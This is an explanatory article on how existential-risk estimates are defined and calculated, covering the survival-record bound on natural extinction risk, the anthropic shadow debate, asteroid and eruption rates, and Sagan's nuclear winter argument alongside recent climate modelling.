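# Estimates of Existential Risk from Nature and from Technology: Expert Surveys and Individual Judgments Compared

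## What these estimates measure

An estimate of existential risk is the probability that a person or group assigns to human extinction, or to another disaster that would permanently ruin humanity's prospects. Scientists and philosophers have published such estimates since the 1980s for nuclear war, asteroid impacts, engineered diseases and artificial intelligence, and for all dangers combined. They nearly always rate the dangers that people create far above natural ones. The estimates are hard to compare because two similar figures may refer to different outcomes, such as human extinction and the fall of civilisation. They may also cover different periods, since some estimates run to 2100 and others have no end date.

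### Extinction, existential catastrophe and global catastrophe

Human extinction is the death of every human being. Existential catastrophe is a wider category, which in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) includes both the premature end of intelligent life that began on Earth and "the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". Existential risk is the probability of such a catastrophe or, more loosely, a danger that could cause one. *The Precipice* (Ord, 2020) sorts existential catastrophes by what they leave behind: a world without humans, a world whose civilisation never recovers, or a world whose civilisation is intact but permanently stuck in a terrible form.

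A global catastrophe kills a large part of humanity (several surveys put the threshold at a tenth) but leaves recovery possible. If a nuclear war kills most people and ends industrial society, but the survivors' descendants rebuild it over a thousand years, the war is a global catastrophe but not an existential one. If they never rebuild it, the war is an existential catastrophe, even though humans survive. Bostrom thinks civilisation would probably recover even from a complete collapse, so anyone who predicts a permanent collapse needs to explain what would prevent recovery, such as the loss of a vital resource.

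A permanent dictatorship would be an existential catastrophe even if it killed few people. *Existential Risk and Existential Hope* (Cotton-Barratt and Ord, 2015) imagines a totalitarian regime that rules the Earth for thousands of years, with surveillance so complete that nobody can rebel, until a supervolcano ruins agriculture and everyone starves. The existential catastrophe is the takeover rather than the later extinction, because after the takeover it was only a matter of time before something wiped out humanity. Bostrom's definition gives no clear verdict if the regime's subjects have a slight chance of escape, so the paper proposes defining an existential catastrophe as an event that destroys a large fraction of the future's expected value, meaning the average value of all possible futures, weighted by their probability. *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves, 2023) observes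 that somebody living just after such a takeover could not know for certain that it was permanent, whereas a forecast of extinction at least has a clear outcome.

Bostrom quotes a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit to explain why permanence matters even when a disaster that kills billions is already terrible. Parfit compared peace, a war that kills 99% of people and a war that kills everyone. He thought the gap between the two wars was very much greater than the gap between peace and the 99% war, because only the war that kills everyone also removes all later generations. He supposed that most people see the gap between peace and the 99% war as the greater one.

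U.S. law defines these terms differently from philosophers. In a section of the U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security* that Congress passed in 2022, "existential risk" covers only human extinction, and "global catastrophic risk" covers anything serious enough to significantly harm civilisation or set it back worldwide. Cotton-Barratt and Ord themselves recommend the plainer "extinction risk" wherever it fits. The choice of term affects the estimate, because someone who thinks a lasting dictatorship or a collapse without recovery fairly likely should give a clearly higher figure for existential catastrophe than for extinction. The extinction figure could be higher only in unusual cases. For example, Greaves allows that the loss of *Homo sapiens* might not be an existential catastrophe if other intelligent and sentient beings replaced humans and flourished.

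### Natural and technological risk

Natural risk comes from events that people do not cause, such as asteroid impacts, supervolcanic eruptions and pandemics of natural origin. Technological risk comes from human activity and inventions, such as nuclear war, engineered pandemics and advanced AI. Many authors instead use the term "anthropogenic", which fits climate change better because climate change is not an invention. The distinction matters because the evidence available for estimating the two kinds of risk differs. Humans have survived asteroids and volcanoes for hundreds of thousands of years, but they have, as Bostrom puts it, "no track record of surviving" the threats they are now introducing.

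Some risks could be classified as either natural or human-caused. If a virus that evolved in bats escapes from a laboratory freezer, the classification depends on whether risks are sorted by where the pathogen came from or by what set off the event. If researchers had first altered the virus to make it spread more easily, hardly anyone would call the result natural.

A pandemic can have a natural origin even though human activity creates part of the risk. Beard, Rowe and Fox's (2020) review of methods for estimating existential risk, *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, cites a warning by the researcher David Manheim that the historical record may understate the danger of natural pandemics. Air travel, crowded megacities and factory farms give new diseases opportunities that they lacked in earlier centuries. The review adds that global catastrophes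 usually combine a triggering event, a breakdown that spreads the damage around the world and a failure to limit it. By that account, even an asteroid's death toll depends partly on food stores and governments. Cotton-Barratt and Ord's dictatorship example shows most clearly how hard it can be to classify a risk as natural or human-made. A volcano kills the last humans, so the extinction looks natural, but the existential catastrophe was entirely political.

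### What a probability of a single event means

A weather forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain on many days can check whether it rained on about 30% of them. Nobody can check an estimate of human extinction this way, because extinction happens at most once. People commonly interpret "a 5% chance of extinction this century" in one of three ways, each of which suits some dangers better than others.

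An estimate can measure a frequency. If large asteroids have struck the Earth at a certain average rate, researchers can turn that rate into a chance per year. This is harder when the event has never occurred. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* illustrates this "problem of the single case" with a coin that is tossed only once. The frequency of heads can only be 0 or 1, however fair the coin. The frequency of human extinction is zero so far, and will be for as long as anyone is there to calculate it. This is an example of an observation selection effect, a bias in evidence that arises because only survivors can observe it.

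One can instead use a larger group of cases, but it isn't obvious which one. Humans belong to the mammals, to the genus *Homo*, and to the group of species known to have built nuclear weapons, which has no other members. Extinction rates for mammals in general provide little information about the risk from having nuclear weapons. Philosophers call the difficulty of choosing a group the reference class problem. It affects ordinary life as well. The estimate of a person's chance of reaching 80 depends on whether one counts them among men, non-smokers or philosophy professors, but statistics exist for each of those groups.

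An estimate may also be the output of a model. Researchers split an event that has never happened into steps that have happened or are easier to judge, then multiply the probabilities. Beard and colleagues describe how Martin Hellman treated a nuclear war arising from a crisis like the 1962 Cuban missile crisis as a sequence of four events. Others estimated the chance that influenza research would start a pandemic by combining the chance of a laboratory infection with the chance that containment then fails. The method is clear but not necessarily objective. Two teams that used the same simple model for the same influenza research reached results that differed by a factor of more than ten million.

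A model can also be wrong in ways its makers have not noticed, and Bostrom argues that for very small probabilities this may be most of the risk. Suppose an analysis puts the chance of some disaster at one in a billion, but there is a one in a thousand chance that the analysis contains a serious mistake. If the true chance of disaster in that case is one in a thousand, multiplying the two gives one in a million, which is a thousand times the original estimate.

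The remaining meaning is a degree of belief, and most estimates of existential risk are of this kind. A 5% chance of extinction expresses how strongly someone expects it, given what they know. A traditional way to measure such a belief is by betting. A person who believes something to degree 5% regards 5 pence as a fair price for a ticket that pays £1 if it happens. Nobody could collect on a bet that humanity will go extinct, so in this case the price is hypothetical.

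Bostrom takes the relevant probability to be roughly the degree of belief that an ideally reasonable observer would hold given the evidence now available. He illustrates this with a cave that may or may not contain a hungry lion. The lion is either there or not, but the cave is unsafe for anyone who cannot tell. Such a probability can change when people learn more, even if nothing in the cave has changed. Surveys collect the beliefs of actual people, which may differ from what the evidence warrants.

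### Why researchers ask experts

Researchers often ask people for estimates because there is no record of past extinctions to count and there are few trustworthy models. They call this expert elicitation. Granger Morgan, in *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation*, describes it as a search for "carefully reasoned judgments from experts about an uncertain quantity or process" in their own field. It is common in studies of existential risk. Of the 66 sources that Beard and colleagues reviewed, 45% relied at least partly on the subjective opinion of the author or of others, including every source on AI. The U.S. Code also calls for an assessment of global catastrophic and existential risk every ten years, which must include expert estimates.

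Asking many people may help because their errors can partly cancel out. This works only if they judge independently and each has some relevant information. People who go to the same conferences and read the same books may share errors, which a larger sample would not cancel out.

Morgan also warns against treating elicitation as a cheap replacement for research. A paper related to his talk, *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making*, distinguishes topics on which some people know enough to make informed predictions from topics on which nobody does. An astronomer estimating the odds of an asteroid impact can use asteroid catalogues, but it is less obvious who is an expert on the effects of a technology that does not exist yet. Some researchers have therefore turned to superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-term forecasts in scored tournaments. However,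 accuracy on questions such as next year's elections is only indirect evidence of skill at estimating existential risk.

### From one year to a century

Every estimate needs a time horizon, the period it covers. "By 2100" is not a fixed length of time: someone who answered in 2008 was looking 92 years ahead, and someone who answered in 2022 only 78. Other authors give a risk per year. To turn an annual risk *p* into a risk over *n* years, start from survival. The chance of getting through one year is 1 − *p*. The chance of getting through *n* years in a row is that number multiplied by itself *n* times, and whatever is left over is the risk:

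risk over *n* years = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

Bostrom reports that the Stern Review, the British government's 2006 study of the economics of climate change, used an extinction probability of 0.1% a year to work out how much weight to give to future costs and benefits. At that rate, the chance of surviving a century is 0.999^100, or about 90.5%, so the risk over the century is about 9.5%. The century figure is no better founded than the annual one it is calculated from, and Beard and colleagues class the Stern figure among opinions that come without clear reasoning.

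Adding up a hundred annual risks of 0.1% gives 10%, close to the correct figure of 9.5%. Addition is much less accurate for larger risks. A hundred annual risks of 1% add up to 100%, but the correct figure is 63%, which is 100% minus the product of the chances of surviving each year. The same method works for longer periods. A 20% risk over fifty years, if it continued unchanged, would become 36% over a hundred, because the chance of surviving both halves is 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%.

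The formula holds only if the annual risk is constant, which is reasonable for asteroids but doubtful for almost anything people do. If an invention carries a 10% chance of catastrophe, all of it within a single decade, then the risk is 10% over the century and still 10% over the next thousand years. Treating that 10% as a steady rate per century would give 65% for the millennium. When the risk varies, one has to multiply together the separate survival chances for each year, which requires a view about which years are dangerous.

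### Medians and means

Surveys usually summarize many answers with a single figure. Suppose five people put the chance of extinction this century at 0%, 1%, 2%, 7% and 50%. The median, which is the middle answer when they are sorted by size, is 2%. The mean, which is their sum divided by five, is 12%. Both are valid, but the mean is more sensitive to extreme answers. If the most worried person had answered 90%, the mean would rise to 20% while the median stayed at 2%. Answers about extinction are often lopsided in this way, with many near zero and a few very high, so a reader who does not know which average a survey used can be off by a factor of several.

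Most surveys in this field use the median, according to Beard and colleagues. The medians for separate dangers need not add up to the median for the total. Suppose three people each assign 9% to a different danger and 0% to the other two. The median for each danger is 0%, but the median for the total is 9%. The means do add up, at 3% for each danger, though a few extreme answers can dominate a mean.

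### Conditional estimates

Some estimates are conditional, meaning they assume that another event happens first. For instance, surveys have asked AI researchers how good or bad the long-run effects of "high-level machine intelligence" would be, defined as machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The answers assume that someone builds such machines, so the overall risk from them is the conditional estimate multiplied by the chance that they are built. If a respondent sees a 50% chance that the machines arrive this century and a 10% chance of catastrophe if they do, the risk by that route is 5%, and quoting the 10% without the condition would overstate it by a factor of two.

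The multiplication works for one person's answers, but not for the medians of a group, as Beard and colleagues point out. Three invented respondents show how far apart the results can be:

| Respondent | Chance that the machines arrive this century | Chance of catastrophe if they do | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 2% | 1.8% |
| B | 20% | 10% | 2% |
| C | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Median | 50% | 10% | 2% |

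Multiplying the two medians gives 5%, although the median respondent puts the overall risk at 2%. Multiplying the two means also gives too high a figure, about 11%, when the mean of the three overall risks is 9.6%. The only safe method is to multiply each person's answers before averaging, which requires that the same people answered both questions.

Many estimates also depend on an unstated assumption about how hard people will try to prevent the disaster. A respondent who expects people to heed a warning will give a lower number than one who expects them to ignore it, even if they agree about everything else. Beard and colleagues generally read the estimates they review as based on the assumption that preventive efforts will continue at roughly their level when the estimate was made. They suspect that this overstates the danger, since new technology and better government could reduce it,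 but they also note that economic growth may make the world more fragile.

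## Natural risk calculated from humanity's survival record

*Homo sapiens* has survived at least 200,000 years of asteroids, eruptions, ice ages and diseases. Such long survival would be very unlikely if natural events had a high chance of killing everyone, so its length puts an upper limit on natural risk. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) calculates that limit. It covers all natural hazards, including any not yet discovered, which adding up the risks from known hazards would leave out.

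### From 200,000 years of survival to a risk per century

Suppose that natural events have the same chance *p* of wiping out humanity every year. The chance of surviving 200,000 years in a row is then

(1 − *p*)^200,000

Trying different values of *p* shows which ones fit the record. If the risk were 1 in 10,000 a year, or about 1% a century, humanity would have had roughly one chance in 500 million of lasting this long. Ord makes the same argument in AlterNet's *Why this philosopher fears we have a 1 in 6 chance* (2020), noting how unlikely anyone would be to survive "2,000 1 percent risks in a row". The chance of surviving is slightly under one in a million if the risk is 1 in 14,000 a year, and about one in ten if it is 1 in 87,000 a year.

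Snyder-Beattie and colleagues conclude that the annual risk of human extinction from natural causes is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 and probably below 1 in 87,000. Over a century, these limits are equivalent to about 0.7% (1 in 140) and 0.1% (1 in 870).

The paper uses a continuous version of the formula, in which the chance of surviving *t* years at an annual extinction rate *μ* is e^(−*μt*). Setting this equal to one in ten gives *μ* = 2.3/*t*, and setting it equal to one in a million gives *μ* = 13.8/*t*. A record twice as long therefore halves the ceiling, so it matters when one starts counting:

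| Start of the record | Length in years | Risk per century at which survival has one chance in ten | Risk per century at which survival has one chance in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modern human fossils in Ethiopia | 200,000 | 0.1% | 0.7% |
| Fossil from Morocco | 315,000 | 0.07% | 0.4% |
| Split from the Neanderthals | 588,000 | 0.04% | 0.2% |
| Origin of the genus *Homo* | 2 million | 0.01% | 0.07% |

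The figures for the whole genus are the lowest, but they are estimates of the risk that all of its species die out. A genus with several species can survive the loss of one, and *Homo* has lost all but one of its species. The genus's two million years of survival is therefore weaker evidence about the safety of any single species than it appears from the table.

These ceilings are not estimates of the risk, which could be much lower. The survival record fits a risk of 1 in a billion even better than it fits 1 in 87,000, and Ord's own figure for all natural risks together, 1 in 10,000 a century, is far below 1 in 870. "One in a million" is the chance that humanity would have survived if the risk were as high as the ceiling, not the chance that the risk exceeds the ceiling. Someone with very strong independent reasons to expect a high risk could still believe in one after seeing the record.

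If the risk varied over time, the same calculation limits its average over the whole period. If farming, medicine and a larger, more widespread population have made natural disasters less dangerous, the present risk is lower than the past one, so the limit still holds. It fails only where people have made a natural danger worse, as air travel may have done for pandemics. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues calculate that anyone who puts the chance of extinction from a natural disease above 1 in 1,000 a year must believe that modern conditions have multiplied the danger by at least 14, or by at least 870 if the limit is based on the record of the whole genus Homo.

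### Other human species and other mammals

Species similar to humans survived longer than one might expect if natural risk to humans were close to the ceiling. *Homo erectus* lasted more than 1.7 million years and *Homo habilis* about 700,000. The median for hominins, the group that includes humans and their extinct close relatives, is about 620,000 years, or 970,000 after a correction for gaps in the fossil record. Lifespans of that length imply an extinction risk of about 1 in 10,000 per century. *Homo sapiens* may have caused some of these extinctions, which would make the natural risk lower still.

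Extinction rates for mammals in general give similar figures. The highest estimate that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite is 1.8 extinctions a year for every million species, or about 1 in 5,600 per species per century. *Vertebrates on the brink as indicators of biological annihilation*, a study of present-day extinctions, uses almost the same background rate, 2 species in every 10,000 per century. *Estimating the normal background rate of species extinction* (De Vos, Joppa and colleagues, 2015) argues that the true rate is well below 1 per million species a year.

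All of these rates are below the ceiling of 1 in 870 per century. The highest mammal rates are slightly above the 1 in 8,700 derived from the record of the genus *Homo*, but humans live on every continent and eat almost anything, so a typical mammal is a poor comparison. Mass extinctions happen much less often than any of the ceilings would allow. Palaeontologists recognise five major ones in the past 541 million years, and counting 13 smaller ones brings the average to one every 30 million years.

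### The anthropic shadow

Only survivors can examine the survival record, so one might doubt whether it is any evidence of safety. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) develops this worry about observation selection effects. The "anthropic shadow" is the part of possible history that nobody could observe, because its events would have prevented observers from existing.

The main example used by Ćirković and colleagues is a huge volcanic eruption that has a 50% chance of occurring in a given million years and leaves humanity a 10% chance of survival. Of 100 planets like Earth, 50 would have an eruption, and people would survive on five of those. People would then remain on 55 planets, of which five, or one in eleven, had an eruption. Survivors who took that frequency as the true chance would estimate 9% instead of 50%, which is too low by a factor of 5.5. This factor is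 larger for deadlier events. For events that would certainly kill everyone, they conclude that people should have "no confidence in historically based probability estimates".

They expect the bias to affect estimates for asteroid impacts, supereruptions, nearby exploding stars and extreme solar flares, to the extent that those estimates rely on traces left on Earth. They point to the lack of very large, recent craters in a chart of known craters by age and size. They accept that evidence from beyond Earth reduces the problem. For example, astronomers can study the stars near the Sun to estimate the chance that a passing star will disrupt Earth's orbit, and this estimate doesn't depend on what has happened on Earth.

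Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested how far the effect could distort their own ceiling. They supposed that early humans had to take some further step, such as developing language or science, before they could study their own past. If this step happens by chance at a constant rate, the ceiling rises by less than a factor of two, however rare the step is. This is because a species at high risk that takes the step at all will probably have taken it early, so its history will be short. If species like ours typically died out within 1,000 years and the step took a million years on average, nearly all of the few that took it before dying out would look back on a history of about 1,000 years, whereas humans look back on 200,000.

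This method gets no information about the risk from the survival record if the step always takes the same long time. If scientists could not have appeared in under 200,000 years, every scientist would belong to a species that had survived at least that long, whatever the risk. The paper argues that such a fixed delay is implausible. Artwork, advanced tools and other signs of modern behaviour appear in parts of Africa as early as 164,000 years ago, but became widespread in Europe and western Asia only about 45,000 years ago. If some groups could be more than 100,000 years ahead of others, the whole species could presumably have developed faster or slower than it did.

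Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that the correction was never needed. He agrees that survivors on dangerous planets see misleadingly few disasters, but there are very few such survivors, and the 5.5 calculation leaves this out. A larger version of the volcano example shows the effect. Take a million planets where an eruption has a 50% chance of occurring in each period, and a million quieter ones where the chance is one in eleven. On both, people have a 10% chance of surviving each eruption. After eleven periods:

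| | Dangerous planets | Quieter planets |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an eruption per period | 50% | 9% |
| Planets that still have people | about 1,400 | about 391,000 |
| Of these, planets with exactly one past eruption | about 540 | about 38,600 |

Among surviving planets, a history with one eruption is about four times as common on the dangerous ones (39% against 10%), an effect called the anthropic shadow. But survival is about 280 times as common on the quieter planets. Someone who knows only that their planet has had one eruption in eleven periods is therefore about 72 times as likely to live on a quieter planet, where the true chance matches the observed frequency, as on a dangerous one.

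Thomas also imagines a Martian who studies Earth's history from a safe distance. She could have found that everyone on Earth had died, so finding that they survived gives her evidence that the risk was low. Thomas sees no reason for a human historian with the same facts to reach a different conclusion.

He applies the same reasoning to the 2019 paper. Its correction assumes that humans lived long enough to study their past, then calculates what further evidence the length of the record provides. But living that long is also evidence of low risk. When the calculation includes that evidence, the upper limit is again the original 1 in 14,000 a year, even if science always takes 200,000 years to develop.

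This conclusion depends on treating one's own existence as ordinary evidence, and Thomas acknowledges that philosophers disagree about how to do so. The same dispute underlies the doomsday argument, which the philosopher John Leslie used in his estimate. In an online discussion of *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, the blogger Scott Alexander raised the case of habitable planets. Most planets probably cannot support life, yet everyone lives on one that can. This shows why Earth may be a poor guide to other planets, but it does not obviously affect the argument about the risk to humanity, which depends on how dangerous Earth itself is. *Revisiting the Fermi Paradox* (2026) concerns life on planets in general, so it has better reason to say that life's survival here permits no "meaningful deductions" about how likely that survival was. It still treats extinction as improbable, partly because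 life on Earth has proved resilient.

The dispute has little effect on the upper bound on natural risk. Either the bound needs no correction, or it rises by less than a factor of two unless human development followed an almost fixed timetable. The extinction rates of other mammals, which do not depend on whether humans survived, also support the bound.

### How often large impacts and eruptions happen

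Estimates for particular hazards provide a separate check. For asteroids, the best evidence now comes from telescope observations, which avoid any bias in Earth's crater record. *NEOMOD 3* (2024), a model of the asteroids that pass near Earth, estimates that objects more than 1 km across hit Earth once every 570,000 to 660,000 years on average. For objects over 5 km, it estimates one impact about every 33 million years, compared with the older figure of one every 6 million years that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues used.

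Eruption rates are far less certain. For eruptions that eject more than 1,000 cubic kilometres of material, the 2019 paper cites one estimate of once every 1.1 million years and a more recent one of once every 17,000 years. Flood basalts, vast outpourings of lava that geologists have linked to mass extinctions, occur about once every 20 to 30 million years.

| Event | Average interval in years | Chance per century |
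|---|---|---|
| Eruption of over 1,000 cubic km | 17,000 to 1.1 million | 1 in 170 to 1 in 11,000 |
| Asteroid over 1 km | 570,000 to 660,000 | 1 in 5,700 to 1 in 6,600 |
| Flood basalt | 20 to 30 million | 1 in 200,000 to 1 in 300,000 |
| Asteroid over 5 km | about 33 million | 1 in 330,000 |
| Dangerously close supernova | 100 million | 1 in 1 million |
| Dangerous gamma-ray burst | 170 million | 1 in 1.7 million |

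These are long-run averages, and for asteroids the coming century is probably safer than average. In 1998, when astronomers knew of only about 20% of the asteroids larger than 1 km, the US Congress ordered NASA to search for them, according to Astronomy (2025). NASA now lists 874, with an estimated 50 still to find. If none of the known ones is on course to hit Earth this century, the chance of an impact of this size falls from about 1 in 6,000 to about 1 in 110,000. Impact predictions are reliable only for a limited time, because small errors in an asteroid's position grow until, after a few centuries, it could be anywhere along its orbit (*The hazardous km-sized NEOs of the next thousands of years*, 2023).

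### Why most of these disasters would not cause extinction

The table gives the chance that an event occurs. The chance of extinction is that figure multiplied by the chance that the event kills everyone, which may be tiny. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of possible causes, notes that to cause extinction, a catastrophe would have to kill almost all humans across the wide range of environments they inhabit and leave any survivors unable to support themselves or reproduce. People would also have to fail to adapt.

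If an eruption of over 1,000 cubic kilometres happens every 17,000 years, *Homo sapiens* has lived through about twelve. The most severe eruption of the past 2 million years, at Toba in Indonesia, happened 74,000 years ago. Ćirković and colleagues call it perhaps the only existential catastrophe that almost happened, because it may have reduced humanity to about 1,000 people. Later evidence makes such a narrow escape look less likely. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite climate records from Africa with no sign of a severe volcanic winter, and archaeological sites in South Africa where people thrived before and after the eruption. Most other great apes show no population crash at the time either. However, the climate records average over decades, so they might not show a few terrible years followed by a quick recovery.

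For asteroids, the estimate of extinction risk depends mainly on how large an asteroid would have to be to cause extinction. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues consider the possibility that only asteroids larger than 5 km threaten extinction. Salotti's *Humanity extinction by asteroid impact* (2022) sets the threshold at about 100 km. He thinks a 10 km asteroid would threaten large populations but leave some places on Earth where people could survive. A 100 km asteroid would boil the upper ocean and heat the whole surface by up to several hundred degrees, and even people in shelters would probably die out eventually.

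From craters on the Moon, Salotti estimates that Earth has between 0.03 and 0.37 impacts of that size per billion years, or a chance of between 1 in 330 million and 1 in 27 million per century. His figure for the next hundred years is much lower because no asteroid that large is now near Earth, and a new one would normally take so long to arrive that he expects centuries of warning, enough time to settle Mars. The remaining risk comes from giant comets from the outer solar system, which might give less than five years' warning. He estimates that about 1.5 of them are on orbits that cross Earth's, that each returns every 165,000 years, and that each return has a 2.4 in a billion chance of hitting Earth. Together, these figures give a risk of about 2 in a trillion for the next century.

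News coverage has given Salotti's estimate for the next century as 1 in 300 million, which is close to the long-run average from the lower crater count. His own figure is more than a thousand times smaller. He allows for an error of one or two orders of magnitude, and the number of giant comets is largely extrapolated from the number of smaller ones.

Whichever threshold is right, these hazards account for only a small part of the maximum risk consistent with the survival record, 1 in 870 per century. The remainder may not be real risk, or it may include risk from natural pandemics and unidentified hazards.

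### Why the argument does not cover nuclear weapons or AI

A short survival record cannot rule out a high risk. *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* (2026), on the safety of space settlements, gives a general formula for something that has never failed. After *E* years without a catastrophe, the highest annual rate compatible with the record, at the usual 95% standard, is −ln(0.05)/*E*, or about 3/*E*. For 200,000 years of survival, this upper limit is 1 in 67,000 a year. For the roughly 80 years that nuclear weapons have existed, it is 3.7% a year, a rate that would make extinction within a century about 98% likely.

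Even this calculation is generous, because it assumes that the risk is the same every year. The same paper warns against pooling the operating records of different designs, and the nuclear arsenals of 1950, 1985 and today differ in size, speed and ownership. There is even less data for AI, because systems powerful enough to threaten human survival have existed for a few years at most, if at all, and each new generation can do things the last could not.

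A low upper bound on natural risk therefore does not show that technological risk is high. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues believe technological risk is greater, but say this judgement relies far more on speculation. They note that President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and even. If one nuclear war in a thousand would cause extinction, the risk of extinction in 1962 was at least 1 in 3,000, more than four times the highest of their upper bounds on annual natural risk. However, Kennedy's odds were his own impression, and the one in a thousand is an assumption.

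## Carl Sagan on nuclear war and asteroids

Kennedy's odds were for the outbreak of a nuclear war, not for human extinction. In 1983 the American astronomer Carl Sagan argued that such a war could kill everyone, including people in countries that no bomb had hit. His *Foreign Affairs* article, *Nuclear War and Climatic Catastrophe*, explained to general readers a study that he and four colleagues were about to publish in *Science*. It gives no probability for either nuclear war or extinction. Sagan's strongest statement is that there is "a real danger of the extinction of humanity", but he also writes that "we do not and cannot know that the worst would happen". He quotes a group of biologists who said only that extinction "cannot be excluded". The closest he comes to a number is saying that it is wise to contemplate the worst, especially when its probability is "not extremely small".

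Sagan still gave no figure when someone asked him about extinction at a conference two years later. In the published version, *Long-Term Consequences of and Prospects for Recovery from Nuclear War* (1986), he compares the uncertainty to Russian roulette with an unknown number of loaded chambers. Someone about to pull the trigger would hardly act differently if told that one chamber was loaded rather than five. The analogy gives a good reason to avoid nuclear war, but it is less useful for weighing nuclear war against other dangers, which depends heavily on how likely extinction is.

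Sagan also distrusted very small official probabilities. In a note added in May 1986, just after the Chernobyl disaster, he pointed out that Soviet experts had put the chance of a meltdown at 1 in 10,000 a year. One accident does not disprove that estimate, but it is much easier to explain if the true rate was higher.

### The 500 trillion people who might never live

The best-known number in the 1983 article measures what extinction would cost, not how likely it is. Some people had argued that a war that killed everyone would be only about ten times worse than one that killed several hundred million. Sagan, like Parfit, also counted the future generations that would be lost. He assumed a constant population, an average lifetime of about 100 years and a further 10 million years of survival, which he took to be typical of a successful species. He does not state the population, but his result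 implies about 5 billion:

(10 million years ÷ 100 years) × 5 billion people = 500 trillion people

That is a million times the death toll of a war that killed 500 million people. By this reckoning, a one in a million chance of extinction is as bad as the certain loss of 500 million lives. Sagan does not draw this conclusion, but it helps explain how he could call for drastic arms cuts without estimating the risk.

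The total depends heavily on how long humanity would otherwise last. If that were about 620,000 years, the median lifespan of hominin species, the total would fall to 31 trillion, still 62,000 times the toll of the smaller war. A more basic objection is that people who are never born may not count as victims. But Sagan also listed other losses: culture, science, and the meaning that descendants give to their ancestors' lives.

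### How nuclear war could cool the Earth

Nuclear explosions over cities would start huge fires that would produce black, oily smoke. Strong fires could carry some of the soot into the stratosphere, where no rain would wash it out. The soot would absorb sunlight, heating the air around it and leaving the ground below dark and cold. Crops would fail, and many people who had survived the bombs would starve. Sagan and his colleagues also considered dust thrown up by explosions at ground level, radioactive fallout, and damage to the ozone layer, which would let in more ultraviolet light once the smoke cleared.

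Their main scenario was a war with 10,400 explosions and a total yield of 5,000 megatons (5 billion tons of TNT). The most surprising result came from a much smaller war, in which 100 megatons, or 0.8% of the world's strategic arsenal, burned the centres of 100 cities. Even this cooled the northern continents by roughly as much as an ice age, though only for months. Sagan put the threshold for a climatic catastrophe very roughly at 500 to 2,000 warheads. The United States and the Soviet Union together had close to 50,000 nuclear weapons, about 18,000 of them strategic.

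Past nuclear tests could not settle whether Sagan's prediction of cooling was right. They had released hundreds of megatons without detectable cooling, but over many years, and in deserts and on coral atolls where there was little to burn. Sagan called the long-term effects of nuclear war "not a problem amenable to experimental verification", adding "at least not more than once". His calculation was also simple, covering only the vertical movement of smoke. He expected that including winds would reduce the cooling by about 30%, for instance from 40°C to 30°C.

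Sagan's argument that a frozen summer would lead to extinction was weaker than his argument that burning cities would cause one. In 1986 he cited an international study of how many people the Earth could feed. If every country had to live on its own farming, without imported fuel, fertiliser or seed, the estimate was about a tenth of the population of the time, or some hundreds of millions. If people had to live as hunter-gatherers, it was about 50 million. These figures left out deaths from cold, radiation and disease, but even the lower one is far from extinction. Sagan's case for extinction relied on several harms making one another worse. For example, birds might die while the insects they eat survived and spread disease among people with immune systems weakened by radiation. He acknowledged that scientists understood such combinations poorly.

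### Climate modelling in 2025 and 2026

In modern climate models, enough soot in the stratosphere still causes severe cooling. *Willful ignorance of the global impact of nuclear war* (Robock, Xia and Mian, 2026) reviews results for two standard cases. A war between India and Pakistan that put 5 million tonnes of soot into the stratosphere would cut world production of maize, wheat, rice and soybeans by about 12% in the first year. A war between the United States and Russia might produce 150 million tonnes, and the resulting famine would kill about 6 billion people.

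The second figure assumes that international trade stops and that each country feeds as many people as it can well enough to stay normally active, while everyone else starves. It leaves out the loss of fertiliser, transport and public order, so Robock and colleagues think that models like this probably underestimate the harm. Six billion famine deaths would be a global catastrophe but not necessarily an existential one, since roughly a quarter of today's population would remain, before subtracting those killed directly.

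Other recent studies find effects far from the fighting. Researchers at the University of Exeter simulated a small nuclear war on the border between Ukraine and Russia. In the simulation, the Northern Hemisphere cooled by about 1°C in the first year, and the climate disruption lasted about six years (*Nuclear War at Ukraine-Russia border could trigger years of global climate disruption*). *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026) examines the ozone damage that Sagan described and estimates that even a nuclear war between India and Pakistan would cause thousands of extra deaths from skin cancer.

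Scientists disagree mainly about how much soot would reach the stratosphere. Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, finds that university and civilian government researchers usually expect severe cooling, while scientists at the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons usually do not. Although motives cannot settle how a modern city burns, Ross thinks the laboratories' interests have shaped their judgement. He also says that neither side has been politically neutral.

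The US National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a review requested by Congress, did not settle the question either. The committee ran no models itself. It found that researchs know too little about what would burn in a city, how the fires would spread and how much soot they would produce, and it recommended that modelling groups run the same scenarios and compare results. It also noted that many earlier studies assumed tens of thousands of high-yield warheads, far more than countries now have. The committee's largest scenario has 2,000 warheads, the top of Sagan's threshold range. A United Nations panel will report in 2027.

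Brian Toon, one of Sagan's four co-authors in 1983, still works on the problem. The announcement of his October 2026 lecture, CISAC's *The Science of Nuclear Winter* (2026), gives the range of estimated deaths in a nuclear war as "from none to Earth's population". Estimating extinction risk would require the chance of a large war, the chance that it would put enough soot into the stratosphere, and the chance that nobody would then survive. Climate models help estimate the second and part of the third.

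### The asteroid hazard in 1994

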